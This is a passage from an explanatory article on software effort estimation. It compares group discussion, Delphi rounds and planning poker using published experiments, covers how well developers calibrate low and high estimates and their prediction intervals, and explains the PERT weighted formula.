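Some of Sackman's complaints apply less to software panels. When he timed himself on one questionnaire, he spent 19 seconds on each of its 207 questions, whereas a software estimator may spend hours on a task list. His point about false agreement still holds, and Dalkey and Brown's own figures support it. Sackman rejected both the claim that discussion always works better and the claim that anonymous rounds always do, and he advised investigators to combine the strengths of the two methods.

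RAND and Farquhar probably disagree largely because they asked different kinds of questions. Dalkey's students had no plans or documents to compare, and none of them knew much about telephones in Africa. A software estimate is a sum over many tasks, and one person may know about a task that the others have missed. That person can tell the others in a discussion, but not if the panel only takes the median of their estimates.

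### Twenty professionals and one website

The most detailed software experiment comes from a Norwegian web-development company with about 70 employees. Moløkken-Østvold ran it with Magne Jørgensen and reports it in *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (2004). They chose 20 professionals at random, five from each of four roles: sales and client management, project management, user analysis and programming. Each person received the specification for a real project, a website to publish and sell a technical encyclopaedia, and spent 45 to 60 minutes alone estimating the most likely effort. The participants then formed five groups, with one person from each role, and had about an hour to agree on a figure. Afterwards, each person gave another private estimate.

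| Group | Estimates alone, hours | Average alone | Agreed figure | Average of private estimates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 960 to 1,500 | 1,155 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| B | 585 to 1,820 | 1,274 | 1,500 | 1,475 |
| C | 220 to 1,850 | 908 | 1,550 | 1,193 |
| D | 547 to 914 | 685 | 1,339 | 1,100 |
| E | 900 to 2,286 | 1,418 | 2,251 | 2,250 |
| All | 220 to 2,286 | 1,088 | 1,548 | 1,424 |

The real project took 2,365 hours. All 20 people had initially estimated less than that, so averaging could not cancel overestimates against underestimates. Their average estimate of 1,088 hours was 1,277 hours too low, which was also the average individual error. Discussion reduced that error by 460 hours, or 36%. Four of the five groups agreed on a figure above their members' average, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.024).

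Group D shows most clearly how discussion differs from averaging. Its highest individual estimate was 914 hours, yet the group settled on 1,339. No weighted average of the four original estimates could have produced that result, so the members must have changed their view of what the work involved.

Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen attribute the increase mainly to forgotten activities. Five participants wrote that their own estimates were lower than the group's mainly because they had left out activities when estimating alone. Some groups also found necessary work that none of their members had listed. The researchers filmed the meetings and saw no obvious pressure to sound daring or cautious. All five groups reached a consensus without voting.

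A group can agree on a number that some members don't believe, so the private estimates made afterwards are a useful check on the consensus. Thirteen of the 20 were within 10% of the group's figure, so most people seem to have been persuaded. But three of the four members of group D went back down to 1,000 hours, and the programmer in group C still thought the whole project would take 220.

The experiment covers one project at one firm, and another team might have needed more or less than the 2,365 hours for the same specification. It also had no Delphi group, so it can't show whether anonymous rounds with shared task lists would have worked as well. The groups always worked second, so some of the increase may have come from spending another hour on the specification, which the participants could have done alone.

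A smaller experiment suggests that a checklist can provide some of the benefit of discussion. *Enhancing Delphi Method with Algorithmic Estimates for Software Effort Estimation* (Arnuphaptrairong, 2021) summarises a study by Passing and Shepperd in which 13 master's students estimated a project three times, first by any method they liked, then with a checklist and finally after a group discussion. The checklist raised the estimates, and the discussion had no further effect. The checklist may have already reminded the students of missing work, so they had less left to find in the discussion.

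### Planning poker in a British and a Norwegian team

In *Know when to hold 'em, know when to fold 'em*, Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold describe two field studies of planning poker.

The British team had 8 to 12 developers. It estimated two releases by open discussion, in which someone volunteered a figure and the group looked for agreement, and the next two by planning poker. Under both methods, the median task took exactly the estimated effort. On average, the estimates were 26% above the actual effort with poker and 8% above it with open discussion. These averages exaggerate large overestimates because the researchers divided each error by the actual effort. A one-day task estimated at three days has an error of −200%, while an underestimate's error cannot exceed 100%.

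The developers preferred poker and said it drew everyone into the discussion and revealed more about the tasks. But the better discussions didn't lead to better estimates. The poker releases also came last, when the team knew the product better and may have worked faster than in the earlier releases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

The Norwegian study compared tasks within the same periods. A team of four to six consultants worked in 14-day cycles. Over four cycles, it estimated half of its tasks by planning poker, while a single developer estimated each of the other tasks. Moløkken-Østvold and Haugen (2007), in *Combining Estimates With Planning Poker*, report two results that seem to conflict:

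- For the tasks in the poker half, the group's final figure was higher and more accurate than the average of the members' first figures.
- Accuracy in the poker half was only about the same as in the half with individual estimates, and the poker tasks had the larger average overrun.

On average, the poker tasks overran their estimates by 33%, while the individually estimated tasks finished 4% under. Each error is divided by the smaller of the estimate and the actual effort, so that overruns and underruns count equally. The median task was again exactly on target in both halves, so a minority of poker tasks caused the overrun.

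The two results are compatible because one compares estimates of the same task and the other compares estimates of different tasks. Suppose a panel uses planning poker to estimate a task. The members' first estimates average 8 hours, the group agrees on 10 and the task takes 13. The group's estimate is closer than the average, but the task still overruns it by 30%. Now suppose one developer estimates a different task at 8 hours and finishes it in 8. Planning poker improved the estimate for the first task, but that estimate was still less accurate than the developer's estimate for the second.

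The poker tasks may have been harder to begin with. According to Chuniversiteit's *Using planning poker for combining expert estimates in software projects* (2019), which summarises a later version of the study, the team assigned tasks to the two halves at random, but the median poker task took twice as long as the median task in the other half. With few tasks, random assignment can still leave one half with more of the difficult ones.

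Discussion may also have made the tasks larger. In the poker tasks, developers deleted about twice as many control statements (the instructions that decide which part of a program runs next) and twice as many references between parts of the program, which suggests that they spent time simplifying existing code. A group that discusses a task can find more work worth doing, which the developers may then do. According to Chuniversiteit, the participants also cared more about functionality and satisfied customers than about cost or time. If a panel adds work in this way, comparing estimates with actual effort can't fully separate good forecasting from the effect of a bigger job.

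The first estimates may also have kept the final ones low. Players often raised their estimates by an hour or one card, but the group's final figure was rarely far from the first-round average. If players had overlooked a large problem in the first round, raising the estimate by one card wasn't enough to account for it.

Even within the half that used planning poker, the gain was small. According to Arnuphaptrairong's summary, the later version found that planning poker made estimates less optimistic, but did not find that it made them more accurate than an average. A team that adopts planning poker is more likely to gain a better understanding of the work than more accurate estimates.

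Alhamed and Storer tried planning poker with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, paying them to estimate 30 real issues from open-source projects, as Shape of Code describes. Later participants saw the earlier estimates. Only 321 of the 506 estimates passed a quality check for problems such as a poor justification. The study provides little evidence about ordinary planning poker, where the same people take part in every round and know the software.

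### Anonymous rounds on software projects

Arnuphaptrairong tested Delphi with five Thai professionals with 10 to 17 years of experience. They estimated ten finished projects that had taken 2.5 to 14 person-months. After their first estimates, they saw the predictions of three formal models and could revise their figures. They then received a summary of everyone's answers and revised again, until the group's figure changed by less than 10%.

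| Estimate | Average error, as a share of actual effort |
|---|---|
| Individual estimates | 48.6% |
| Plain average of the five | 41.0% |
| Delphi | 41.0% |

Delphi and the plain average were both significantly more accurate than the individuals, and they differed from each other by only 0.06 percentage points before rounding. Delphi was more accurate than the average on four projects, less accurate on four and equal on two. The models' predictions and the further rounds together added almost no accuracy beyond that of the plain average.

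The experts' shared optimism explains why neither method did better. The projects took 5.6 person-months on average, but the experts' estimates averaged 2.9 and the Delphi estimates 3.0. Both methods underestimated nine of the ten projects. Averaging reduced the error by about a sixth, close to what the formula gives for five people whose errors correlate at 0.6. This comparison is rough because the measured error also includes the experts' constant optimism.

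The experiment used a single group of five volunteers looking at other people's projects. The moderator fed back statistics rather than having the experts exchange task lists, so the experiment tests numerical feedback. It can't rule out that written reasons would help a software panel more than they helped Dalkey's students.

In a study also summarised by Arnuphaptrairong, Gandomani and colleagues examined Wideband Delphi at one company and planning poker at another, using data from completed software. Both methods improved the estimates, and planning poker did better. But each company used only one method, so planning poker's advantage may reflect differences between the companies or their projects.

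In a study outside software, Graefe and Armstrong compared four methods: ordinary meetings, Delphi, a prediction market, and a procedure in which members estimate, talk and estimate again. They assigned 227 students to 44 groups, which answered ten factual questions. The methods did not differ significantly overall. Delphi matched the meetings on eight questions and beat them on two, and it was significantly more accurate than a plain average on three questions. The choice of method seems to matter little when nobody has special knowledge to share.

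### When discussion increases optimism

Discussion can make a group's predictions worse. For *Collaborative planning and prediction*, Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005) asked people to predict, alone and in groups, when they would finish joint tasks ranging from short laboratory exercises to long projects. People were too optimistic on their own, and discussion made them more so. Jarrett (2005) reports in *Is your time always running out?*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, that the studies involved hundreds of participants, many of them business students working on group assignments. The researchers advised forecasters to consider averaging separate predictions instead of holding a discussion.

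This contradicts the experiment at the Norwegian web company, where discussion raised the estimates. There are several possible explanations.

One difference is that the students predicted a finishing date, while the software professionals estimated effort. That distinction matters little for one of the tasks, a puzzle that groups solved in a single sitting, because elapsed time and working time are nearly the same. Discussion made those predictions more optimistic too, even though the groups knew how long others had taken.

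The students were also predicting their own performance and may have wanted to seem positive to their teammates. At the web company, the researchers told participants that nobody had yet chosen the project's staff. This may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Norwegian planning poker team estimated its own work and still became less optimistic.

Rewards for speed could affect how optimistic estimates are. Messervey (2002), in *The planning fallacy and group predictions*, ran three related studies. In the first, people overestimated how long a puzzle would take them. In the other two, they received an incentive, underestimated their times and became more optimistic after discussion. The second study introduced a payment for finishing quickly and information about earlier groups' times together, so the effect of the payment can't be isolated. Half of the participants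 in the last two studies wrote down a private prediction before the discussion. A private first figure, which planning poker relies on, therefore doesn't seem to be enough to prevent discussion from making estimates more optimistic.

Experience is a better-supported explanation. In *On Using Planning Poker for Estimating User Stories* (Mahnič and Hovelja, 2012), 13 student teams built the same student records system, and both they and a group of experts estimated the work by planning poker. The students were too optimistic, and planning poker made them more so. The experts' poker estimates were much closer to the actual effort and tended to be more accurate than the average of their individual estimates. Because the students and experts used the same method on the same work, the task and the procedure are less likely to explain the difference.

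The content of the discussion probably matters too. Buehler and colleagues found that discussion drew attention to the reasons a task would go well, and that this focus accounted for the added optimism. *The Hourglass Is Half Full or Half Empty* (2005) similarly reports that student groups that thought they had little time left had fewer thoughts about success, and made less optimistic predictions, than groups that thought they had plenty, although the deadlines were equally far away. At the web company, by contrast, people from four different roles combined their lists of necessary activities, and every extra activity raised the estimate.

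These explanations overlap because experienced people have more past problems to recall, so their discussions are more likely to identify missing tasks. None of these studies varied the subject of the discussion while keeping the people and the software task the same, so the size of each effect is unknown. Still, the results give a moderator another reason to ask which tasks are missing from the list.

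### Matching the method to the project

Every method here starts with separate estimates, so a manager can collect those first and then decide whether to go further. The task lists are the best guide to that decision. If the lists match and the figures are close, another round will mostly narrow the range. If one list contains a large item that the others lack, the panel needs to share that information before averaging the estimates.

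| Situation | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small, familiar tasks | One experienced person's estimate or a plain average | Individual estimates were about as accurate as planning poker in the Norwegian team |
| New technology or an unfamiliar business area | Separate task lists, then discussion among people in different roles | Each role may know about work that the others miss |
| A dominant manager or strong political interests | Anonymous rounds that also circulate task lists and assumptions | Members can revise their figures without defending them in public |
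| Experts who can't meet | Anonymous rounds, usually no more than two | Most of the gain comes early, and later agreement can be misleading |
| An inexperienced team | A checklist and separate estimates, with experienced outsiders on the panel | Discussion made student teams more optimistic |
| No time for a panel | The average of three to five estimates from people with different knowledge | Averaging captured nearly all of the gain in the Thai experiment |

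The third row follows Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen, who recommend structured methods when people disagree strongly or have prestige at stake. They also suggest keeping group estimation for the most challenging projects and using checklists for the rest. The evidence for the table is uneven, since the row on small tasks relies mainly on one team and the row on politics relies more on research on group pressure than on measured software projects.

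A manager who averages the estimates also has to choose between the mean and the median. The median protects against a typing error or a misread specification, but it also leaves out the estimate of the one person who has seen a real problem, like the database specialist in the library panel's first round.

A company can test the choice on its own projects with little extra work. For each panel, it can record both the first-round average and the final estimate, then compare them with the actual effort when the work is done. If, after a few dozen tasks, the final estimates are no closer to the actual effort than the first-round averages, the company can stop holding the meetings, unless it values them for uncovering work the estimates left out.

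## Asking one person for a low, a most likely and a high value

A manager can't work out how much to hold in reserve from a single figure, whether it comes from a panel or one developer. PERT's low and high values are enough to set a reserve only if the manager and the estimator agree on what they mean, and if the actual effort falls between them as often as the estimator expects.

### What "low" and "high" can mean

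Suppose the manager of the library project asks developer B, who estimated 140 hours for loans and returns, for a minimum and a maximum. B could take the question in three ways:

- as absolute limits, so that the task can't take less than the minimum or more than the maximum;
- as percentiles, so that the task has, say, a 5% chance of taking less than the minimum (the 5th percentile) and a 5% chance of taking more than the maximum (the 95th percentile);
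- as a best case and a worst case, two stories about how the work might go, with no probability attached to either.

Percentiles give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual effort with a stated probability. The probability is 90% for the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

The choice of meaning changes the numbers a great deal. Effort can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so Holm (2011), in *Construction and evaluation of a tool for quantifying uncertainty*, thinks a lopsided curve with a long right-hand tail probably describes it better than the symmetrical normal curve. The table shows what B would answer if B's expectations followed such a curve, with its peak at 140 hours. (The figures come from a lognormal curve on which the natural logarithm of the effort has a standard deviation of 0.4.)

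| What the manager asks for | Low, hours | High, hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10th and 90th percentiles (an 80% range) | 98 | 274 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles (a 90% range) | 85 | 317 |
| 1st and 99th percentiles (a 98% range) | 65 | 417 |
| Absolute limits | 0 | No limit |

B's expectations are the same in every row, but the high value ranges from 274 hours to no limit. A "worst case" could match any row, depending on how bad a case B imagines. If B gives the 95th percentile and the manager reads it as an absolute limit, the manager will hold too little in reserve. On a project with 30 independent tasks, there is a 79% chance that at least one will exceed its 95th percentile.

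The middle value also needs a definition. On B's curve, the most likely value is 140 hours, but the task has about a two-in-three chance of taking longer because most of the probability lies to the right of the peak. The median, which the task has an even chance of exceeding, is 164 hours, and the mean is 178. Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, treats these as three different kinds of estimate and warns that it is misleading to rank estimators without knowing which kind they meant to give.

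Developers mix up the meanings of the limits. *Better Sure than Safe?* (Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, 2004) reports four studies of effort ranges and interviews with some of the participants. Some of the professionals interviewed regarded their minimum and maximum as absolute limits, while others called them "almost certain".

### Asking for more certainty doesn't widen the range

A manager could avoid the confusion by putting the percentage in the question. This works only if people give a wider range when the percentage is higher. Jørgensen's *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals* tests whether they do.

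Jørgensen paid 62 developers their ordinary hourly fees to estimate a small system that would recommend jogging shoes to a shop's customers. Each developer sketched a design, listed the tasks, estimated the most likely effort and gave a minimum and a maximum. He randomly divided the developers into two groups whose instructions differed only in how confident they had to be of their range, 98% in one group and 80% in the other. He explained the percentage as a frequency, such as 98 out of 100 similar situations, because some research suggests that people judge frequencies more realistically than probabilities.

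The two groups gave almost the same ranges. The median minimum was 110 hours in the 98% group and 112 in the 80% group, and the median maximum was 210 and 176. To allow for differences in the estimates themselves, Jørgensen compared relative widths:

relative width = (high − low) / most likely

The median relative width was 0.44 in the 98% group and 0.40 in the 80% group, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.4).

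On a normal curve, a 98% range is 1.8 times as wide as an 80% range. Jørgensen concluded from the recorded estimation errors of 42 in-house projects and 443 smaller tasks that for software the ratio should be about 2.5. The developers in his experiment gave 98% ranges that were 1.1 times as wide as their 80% ranges. The experiment was too small to detect a modest difference reliably, but it would almost certainly have detected one of the expected size.

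Jørgensen and colleagues had earlier seen the same pattern among 105 students in an introductory programming course, who estimated a programming task similar to ones they had done before. Four groups gave ranges at 50%, 75%, 90% and 99% confidence, and the median relative widths were 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. If 0.8 was right for the 50% group, the median width for the 99% group should have been about 3.1.

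In both experiments, each person saw only one percentage. Jørgensen and colleagues think that most developers would give a wider range for 99% than for 50% if asked for both. A manager could therefore try asking each person for two ranges, although neither experiment tested this.

These results are a serious problem for PERT. According to Jørgensen, the method typically requires 90% or 98% ranges but includes no guidance on finding them. He concludes that nobody can trust its calculations if the ranges don't reflect the stated confidence. Adding up ranges from several people makes the problem worse, because each person may have used a different private rule to choose the limits.

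### How often the ranges held

Researchers check ranges by their hit rate, the share that contain the actual effort. If an estimator claims 90% confidence, about 90 out of 100 ranges should contain the actual effort. A lower hit rate means the estimator was overconfident.

Connolly and Dean published the first known study of this kind for software in 1997, *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks*. *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, by Jørgensen and Moløkken, summarises it and several later studies, including an experiment with software professionals that Jørgensen and Teigen reported in *Uncertainty Intervals Versus Interval Uncertainty* (2002). Jørgensen and Sjøberg collected ranges from another 13 professionals for *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*.

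| Who gave the ranges | Certainty requested | Hit rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming students, for their own work | 98% | About 60% | Connolly and Dean |
| Three industrial projects, 49 activities | "Very unlikely" to fall outside | 35% | Jørgensen and colleagues |
| 13 student projects, 195 activities | 90% | 62% | Jørgensen and colleagues |
| 20 professionals, alone, for one website | 90% | 10% | Jørgensen and colleagues |
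| The same 20 people in five teams | 90% | 40% | Jørgensen and colleagues |
| 12 professionals, 30 tasks in blocks of ten | 90% | 64%, 70%, 81% | Jørgensen and Teigen |
| 13 professionals, five tasks each after practice | 90% | 68% | Jørgensen and Sjøberg |

Connolly and Dean's students were advanced programmers who estimated both whole projects and their subtasks. Almost half of the outcomes fell outside the students' 98% ranges, which leave out 1% at each end. The ranges were too narrow whether or not the students split the work into subtasks, and Connolly and Dean found that rewording or reordering the questions made no difference.

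The three industrial projects are the only ones in the table where developers gave ranges as part of their normal work. Jørgensen and colleagues looked at more than 100 projects in six organisations to find them. About 30% of the projects used ranges for individual activities, but only these three recorded the actual effort in a form that could be compared with the ranges. Without such records, developers can't discover that their ranges are too narrow.

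All three projects came within 15% of their estimated total effort, but the actual effort for individual activities fell between the minimum and maximum only 33%, 44% and 21% of the time. The developers' ranges were too narrow on both sides. Optimism doesn't explain the misses, because somewhat more of them fell below the minimum than above the maximum. In one project the ranges had an average relative width of 0.35, and they would have needed about 3.0 to contain 90% of the outcomes.

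The student projects did better, with ranges about twice as wide relative to the estimates. The students had been taught about overconfidence in their course, and nobody expected them to know exactly how long the work would take. Within both the student and the industrial projects, wider ranges were no more likely than narrow ones to include the actual value, so a narrow range did not indicate an accurate estimate.

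The 20 professionals are those who estimated the encyclopaedia website at the Norwegian web company. Eighteen of them gave a maximum below the roughly 2,400 hours it took. The two whose ranges included the actual hours both managed client relations and contracts, while none of the programmers or project managers gave such a range, although they knew more about building the software. The 10% depends heavily on this one project's result. If the website had taken 1,500 hours, nine of the 20 ranges would have included the actual figure.

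### Feedback helps less than expected

The professionals in Jørgensen and Teigen's study learned the actual effort after every task, and their hit rate rose from 64% to 81%. But this improvement took more than 20 tasks, and few developers get such prompt and regular feedback at work.

In *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, Gruschke and Jørgensen had developers both estimate and do the programming. Five students wrote between 14 and 18 small programs each, and ten professional consultants made five changes each to an existing web system. For each task, the researchers calculated three ranges from the most likely estimate instead of asking the developer to set the limits. The developer then stated the probability that the actual effort would fall inside each range. The table gives the average stated probability and then the hit rate.

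| Range, as a share of the most likely estimate | Students, first five tasks | Students, last five tasks | Professionals, tasks 1–3 | Professionals, tasks 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 110% | 50% / 16% | 43% / 8% | 56% / 7% | 62% / 35% |
| 60% to 150% | 82% / 68% | 80% / 64% | 80% / 50% | 81% / 70% |
| 50% to 200% | 96% / 92% | 96% / 88% | 94% / 60% | 91% / 80% |

The students were as overconfident at the end as at the beginning. The professionals' hit rates rose, but their stated probabilities barely changed. Their estimates became more accurate because they were getting to know the web system, but they got no better at judging how wrong an estimate might be.

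Gruschke and Jørgensen judged that three of the five students and perhaps one of the ten professionals learned from the feedback. The people who improved or were realistic from the start mostly used an explicit rule, such as counting how many earlier tasks had ended inside the range, whereas most of the others relied on gut feeling. Some developers also counted a task that ended five minutes outside the range as a hit, and dismissed very large overruns as exceptions they could learn nothing from. With only 15 people and a handful of tasks each, the link between explicit rules and learning is suggestive at best, but such a rule is easy to try.

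### Why people give narrow ranges

One proposed cause is anchoring, in which an estimate stays too close to a number already seen. The estimator has just written down 140 hours as the most likely value, moves down a little for the minimum and up a little for the maximum, and stops too soon. Jørgensen and Sjøberg suggest this explanation, as do Jørgensen and Teigen. It fits the finding that the width of the range hardly changes with the percentage, but neither pair separated the effect of the most likely value from other influences.

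Another cause is the wish to look skilled. One developer told Jørgensen and colleagues that a very wide range would suggest "a total lack of competence" and be useless to the project manager. To test whether managers think this way, the researchers then showed 37 professionals with some project management experience the records of two imaginary developers who had estimated the same five tasks.

In one scenario, both developers claimed 90% confidence. One gave narrow ranges, three of which contained the actual value, and the other gave wide ranges, four of which did. Of the 37 professionals, 35 preferred the developer with the narrow ranges, and 29 thought that developer knew more about the tasks. But 17 thought the developer with the wide ranges better understood the uncertainty, compared with 11 who chose the one with the narrow ranges.

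In the other scenario, the developers gave identical ranges, three of which contained the actual value, but one developer claimed 90% confidence and the other 60%. Fifteen professionals preferred the more confident developer and 14 preferred the other, but by 23 to 3 they thought the less confident developer understood the uncertainty better.

Five tasks are not much to judge a developer by. Someone whose 90% ranges were sound would still score three or fewer out of five about 8% of the time, so a manager could reasonably prefer the tighter ranges on this evidence. But the results do show that developers can expect a wide range to hurt their reputation more than admitting doubt about a given range.

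Students with no manager to impress also gave narrow ranges, so the wish to impress a manager can't be the whole explanation. Jørgensen argues that "overconfidence" may be the wrong diagnosis, and that people ignore the percentage because they can't tell 80% from 98%. A developer who knows how to program a loans screen still needs a record, or at least a memory, of similar tasks to judge how often such work takes more than 180 hours.

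### Combining several people's ranges

Averaging several people's ranges may not solve the problem of each range being too narrow. In *Combination of Software Development Effort Prediction Intervals*, Jørgensen and Moløkken averaged the four minimums and the four maximums from each of the five teams at the Norwegian web company. None of the five averaged ranges contained the 2,400 hours.

Averaging failed because nearly all the maximums were too low. In team E, the client manager's maximum of 3,429 hours would have covered the actual effort, but the other three had given 2,000, 1,181 and 1,080, which brought the average down to 1,923.

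Taking the lowest minimum and the highest maximum in each team did better, with two of the five ranges containing the actual value. But these ranges were very wide, with an average relative width of about 1.9. The ranges that teams agreed on in discussion also contained the actual value in two cases out of five, with an average relative width of only 0.6. These ranges were no wider than the individuals' ranges, but they contained the actual value more often because discussion had raised the most likely estimates.

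Jørgensen and Moløkken therefore favour discussion over mechanical combination, though they warn that a single study can't prove one method is better. A hit rate of 40% is still far below 90%.

### Fixing the range and asking for its probability

The developers' unwillingness to give wide ranges suggests that somebody else should set the limits. Jørgensen, in *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty*, describes a procedure that does this:

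1. The estimator gives the most likely effort.
2. Another person, such as the manager or the moderator, calculates 50% and 200% of that figure.
3. This person asks how probable it is that the actual effort will be more than the 50% value, and how probable it is that it will be less than the 200% value.
4. The estimator answers by recalling how often similar tasks ended outside those limits.
5. The manager records the limits together with both probabilities.

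The limits come from a NASA handbook, which recommends a factor of two in either direction once a team has specified its requirements. The factor falls to 1.4 after preliminary design and 1.05 after system testing.

For loans and returns, the limits are 70 and 280 hours. Suppose developer B looks up 20 similar tasks and finds that one took less than half its estimate and three took more than double. B then gives a 95% chance that the task will take more than 70 hours and an 85% chance that it will take less than 280, which leaves an 80% chance that it will fall in between. The manager can also ask about any other figure that matters, such as the chance that the task will exceed a budget of 200 hours. B puts that chance at 30%, based on the same records.

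Jørgensen and Teigen's experiment supports asking people how likely a fixed range is to contain the actual value. One group of professionals gave 90% ranges, and the other stated probabilities for a fixed range. Over the three blocks of ten tasks, the second group's average stated probabilities were 73%, 71% and 71%, close to its hit rates of 67%, 69% and 73%.

Jørgensen then had two Norwegian companies try the two questions on 70 real projects over about 18 months, with one question chosen at random for each project. On the 47 projects where estimators gave their own 90% ranges, 74% of the ranges contained the actual effort. On the 23 projects with the fixed range, estimators were on average 88% sure of each limit, and the actual effort fell within the limit 87% of the time. The fixed-range projects had larger estimation errors, 36% on average against 22%, so they weren't easier to estimate.

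Some of this success comes from the width of the range. A range from half to double the estimate has a relative width of 1.5, about three times what developers usually choose. Jørgensen accepts that the advantage may shrink or disappear with narrower limits, and his study with Gruschke suggests it might. The professionals in that study gave themselves a 56% chance of being within 10% of the estimate, but were within it only 7% of the time. Even for the range from half to double, they claimed a 94% chance on the early tasks and were right 60% of the time. Changing the question doesn't help estimators who don't consult their past results.

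The fixed range also doesn't help a manager pick out the risky tasks. In the field study, stated uncertainty was only weakly related to the size of the error, and equally so for both questions (a correlation of 0.26 in size). When Jørgensen re-analysed the 2002 experiment, he found that neither group could tell which tasks were the uncertain ones. He also converted the fixed-range answers into 90% ranges. These fell only 2 percentage points short of the claimed 90%, against 24 points for the other group's ranges, but they were wider.

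### Building the range from past errors

A team that has kept its estimates and actual figures can calculate the limits without asking for anybody's confidence. Jørgensen and Sjøberg propose these steps:

1. Choose finished tasks whose estimates were about as uncertain as the new one, for example because the same person estimated work of a similar size and type.
2. For each task, divide the actual effort minus the estimate by the smaller of the two. An error of 1 means that the task took twice the estimate, and −1 means that it took half.
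3. Sort the errors and cut off an equal share at each end. For a 90% range, that is 5% at the bottom and 5% at the top.
4. Turn the two remaining extremes into hours. If the error *e* is negative or zero, the limit is the estimate / (1 − *e*). If *e* is positive, the limit is the estimate × (1 + *e*).

In their example, the extremes are −0.5 and 1.5 and the new estimate is 100 hours. The low value is 100 / (1 + 0.5) = 67 hours, and the high value is 100 × (1 + 1.5) = 250 hours.

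Developer B's 20 earlier tasks might have these errors, in order:

−1.1, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 2.1

If the new task is comparable, there is a 19 in 21 chance, or about 90%, that its error will fall between the smallest and the largest of these. The limits for a 90% range are therefore 140 / 2.1 = 67 hours and 140 × 3.1 = 434 hours. For an 80% range, B uses the second-smallest and second-largest errors, −0.4 and 1.5, which give 100 and 350 hours.

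The table shows these alongside the fixed range and an answer that B might have given unaided. The relative width of that answer is typical of Jørgensen's 62 developers.

| Source of the range | Low, hours | High, hours | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's unaided answer | 120 | 180 | 90% |
| Fixed range, with the probability from B's records | 70 | 280 | 80% |
| Past errors, 80% range | 100 | 350 | 80% |
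| Past errors, 90% range | 67 | 434 | 90% |

Only eight of the 20 earlier errors would fit inside B's unaided range. The two 80% ranges differ because the fixed one leaves a 5% chance below it and a 15% chance above it, while the calculated one leaves 10% on each side. Anyone who later puts such values into a formula needs to know which percentiles they are, because the right weights depend on the percentiles.

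Jørgensen and Sjøberg tried the method on 145 completed tasks. Ranges calculated for 60% certainty contained the actual value 58% of the time, and those for 90% did so 85% of the time. They then compared the method with the judgement of their 13 professionals, whose own 90% ranges contained the actual value 68% of the time. Ranges calculated from each person's earlier errors did so 82% of the time.

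The calculated ranges were also more than twice as wide as the professionals', with a median relative width of 2.8 against 1.3. When the researchers narrowed the calculated ranges until they contained the actual value only 68% of the time, as the professionals' ranges did, they were still wider, at 1.7. People evidently know things about a task that a list of past errors leaves out. They use this knowledge well but overestimate how certain it should make them.

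Holm later built the method into a web tool and tested it on a large Norwegian project with three software suppliers. The method gave reasonably accurate ranges more consistently than a simpler one did, and grouping the tasks by size made the ranges more accurate and narrower.

The list of errors can show a problem with the estimate itself. If nearly all of B's earlier tasks had overrun, even the calculated low value might be higher than 140 hours. B would then have to raise the estimate or explain why this task is different.

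Reminding estimators of their record isn't enough if they still set the low and high values themselves. Jørgensen and Moløkken had 19 teams at a Norwegian company estimate a web system and give a range they were "almost sure" of. Nine of the teams first wrote down how far similar projects had missed their estimates. On average, they recalled that 61% of those projects had overrun by 25% or more, and 14% by more than 100%.

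Remembering past overruns made the ranges narrower, mainly by raising the minimum. In these nine teams, the minimum averaged 88% of the estimate and the maximum 146%. In the other ten, they averaged 71% and 150%. One team recalled that 45% of similar projects had taken more than twice their estimates, but still set its maximum at 120% of its own estimate. The teams were due to present their figures to colleagues and management, which may have made a high maximum harder to defend.

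Jørgensen and Moløkken recommend detailed instructions for turning past errors into limits. They also recommend a facilitator with statistical training who asks for sound reasons whenever a team departs from the calculated limits. On a panel, the moderator could do this. A company without records can begin with the fixed range, save every estimate with its actual effort, and start calculating limits once it has about 20 comparable tasks.

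## Turning the three values into one weighted figure

Suppose a developer thinks a task will most likely take 6 days, and gives a low value of 4 days and a high value of 20. The PERT formula reduces these to a weighted estimate of

(4 + 4 × 6 + 20) / 6 = 8 days,

with a standard deviation of (20 − 4) / 6 = 2.67 days. The weights of 1, 4 and 1 suit only some kinds of low and high values. Other published weights turn the same three numbers into anything from 8.2 to 11 days, depending mostly on what the developer meant by 4 and 20.

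### Why the result is above the most likely value

The task can finish at most 2 days earlier than the most likely value but up to 14 days later. A mean depends on the size of the deviations, so the larger possible delay raises it above the most likely value.

Van Dorp and Kotz (2002), in *A novel extension of the triangular distribution and its parameter estimation*, picture the weights as a small imaginary sample. For the PERT formula, the developer does six such tasks, of which one takes 4 days, four take 6 days each and one takes 20 days. Together they take 48 days, an average of 8 days each. A manager who allowed the most likely 6 days for each task would have planned 36 days and run 12 days over, even though five of the six tasks finished on time.

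The weighted estimate lies one third of the way from the most likely value to the midpoint of the lowest and highest values. Here the midpoint of 4 and 20 is 12, so the estimate is 6 + (12 − 6) / 3 = 8. If the most likely value were also 12, the estimate would be 12.

The Navy Special Projects Office wanted this correction because it expected activities to take longer than their most likely times more often than they took less. The estimates it had already collected supported this, since the most likely time was often closer to the optimistic time than to the pessimistic one.

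The correction matters more when the values are more lopsided. For the 4-6-20 task, the formula adds 33% to the most likely value. Ellwein (1966), in *A Study and Analysis of the Stochastic Model and Assumptions*, quotes a comparison by Western Electric engineers on the Nike-Zeus missile project, where the weighted estimates gave a project time only 2.38% longer than the most likely values did, or about six days in a year. The engineers concluded that asking for three values improved the most likely one, but that they could have done without the formula.

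### The curve behind the formula

To calculate a mean from three values, one has to assume how the probability is spread between them. PERT assumes a beta distribution, a family of curves that lie between two fixed limits. Two numbers, the shape parameters *p* and *q*, determine where the curve peaks and how closely it gathers around the peak. The height of the curve at *t* days is proportional to

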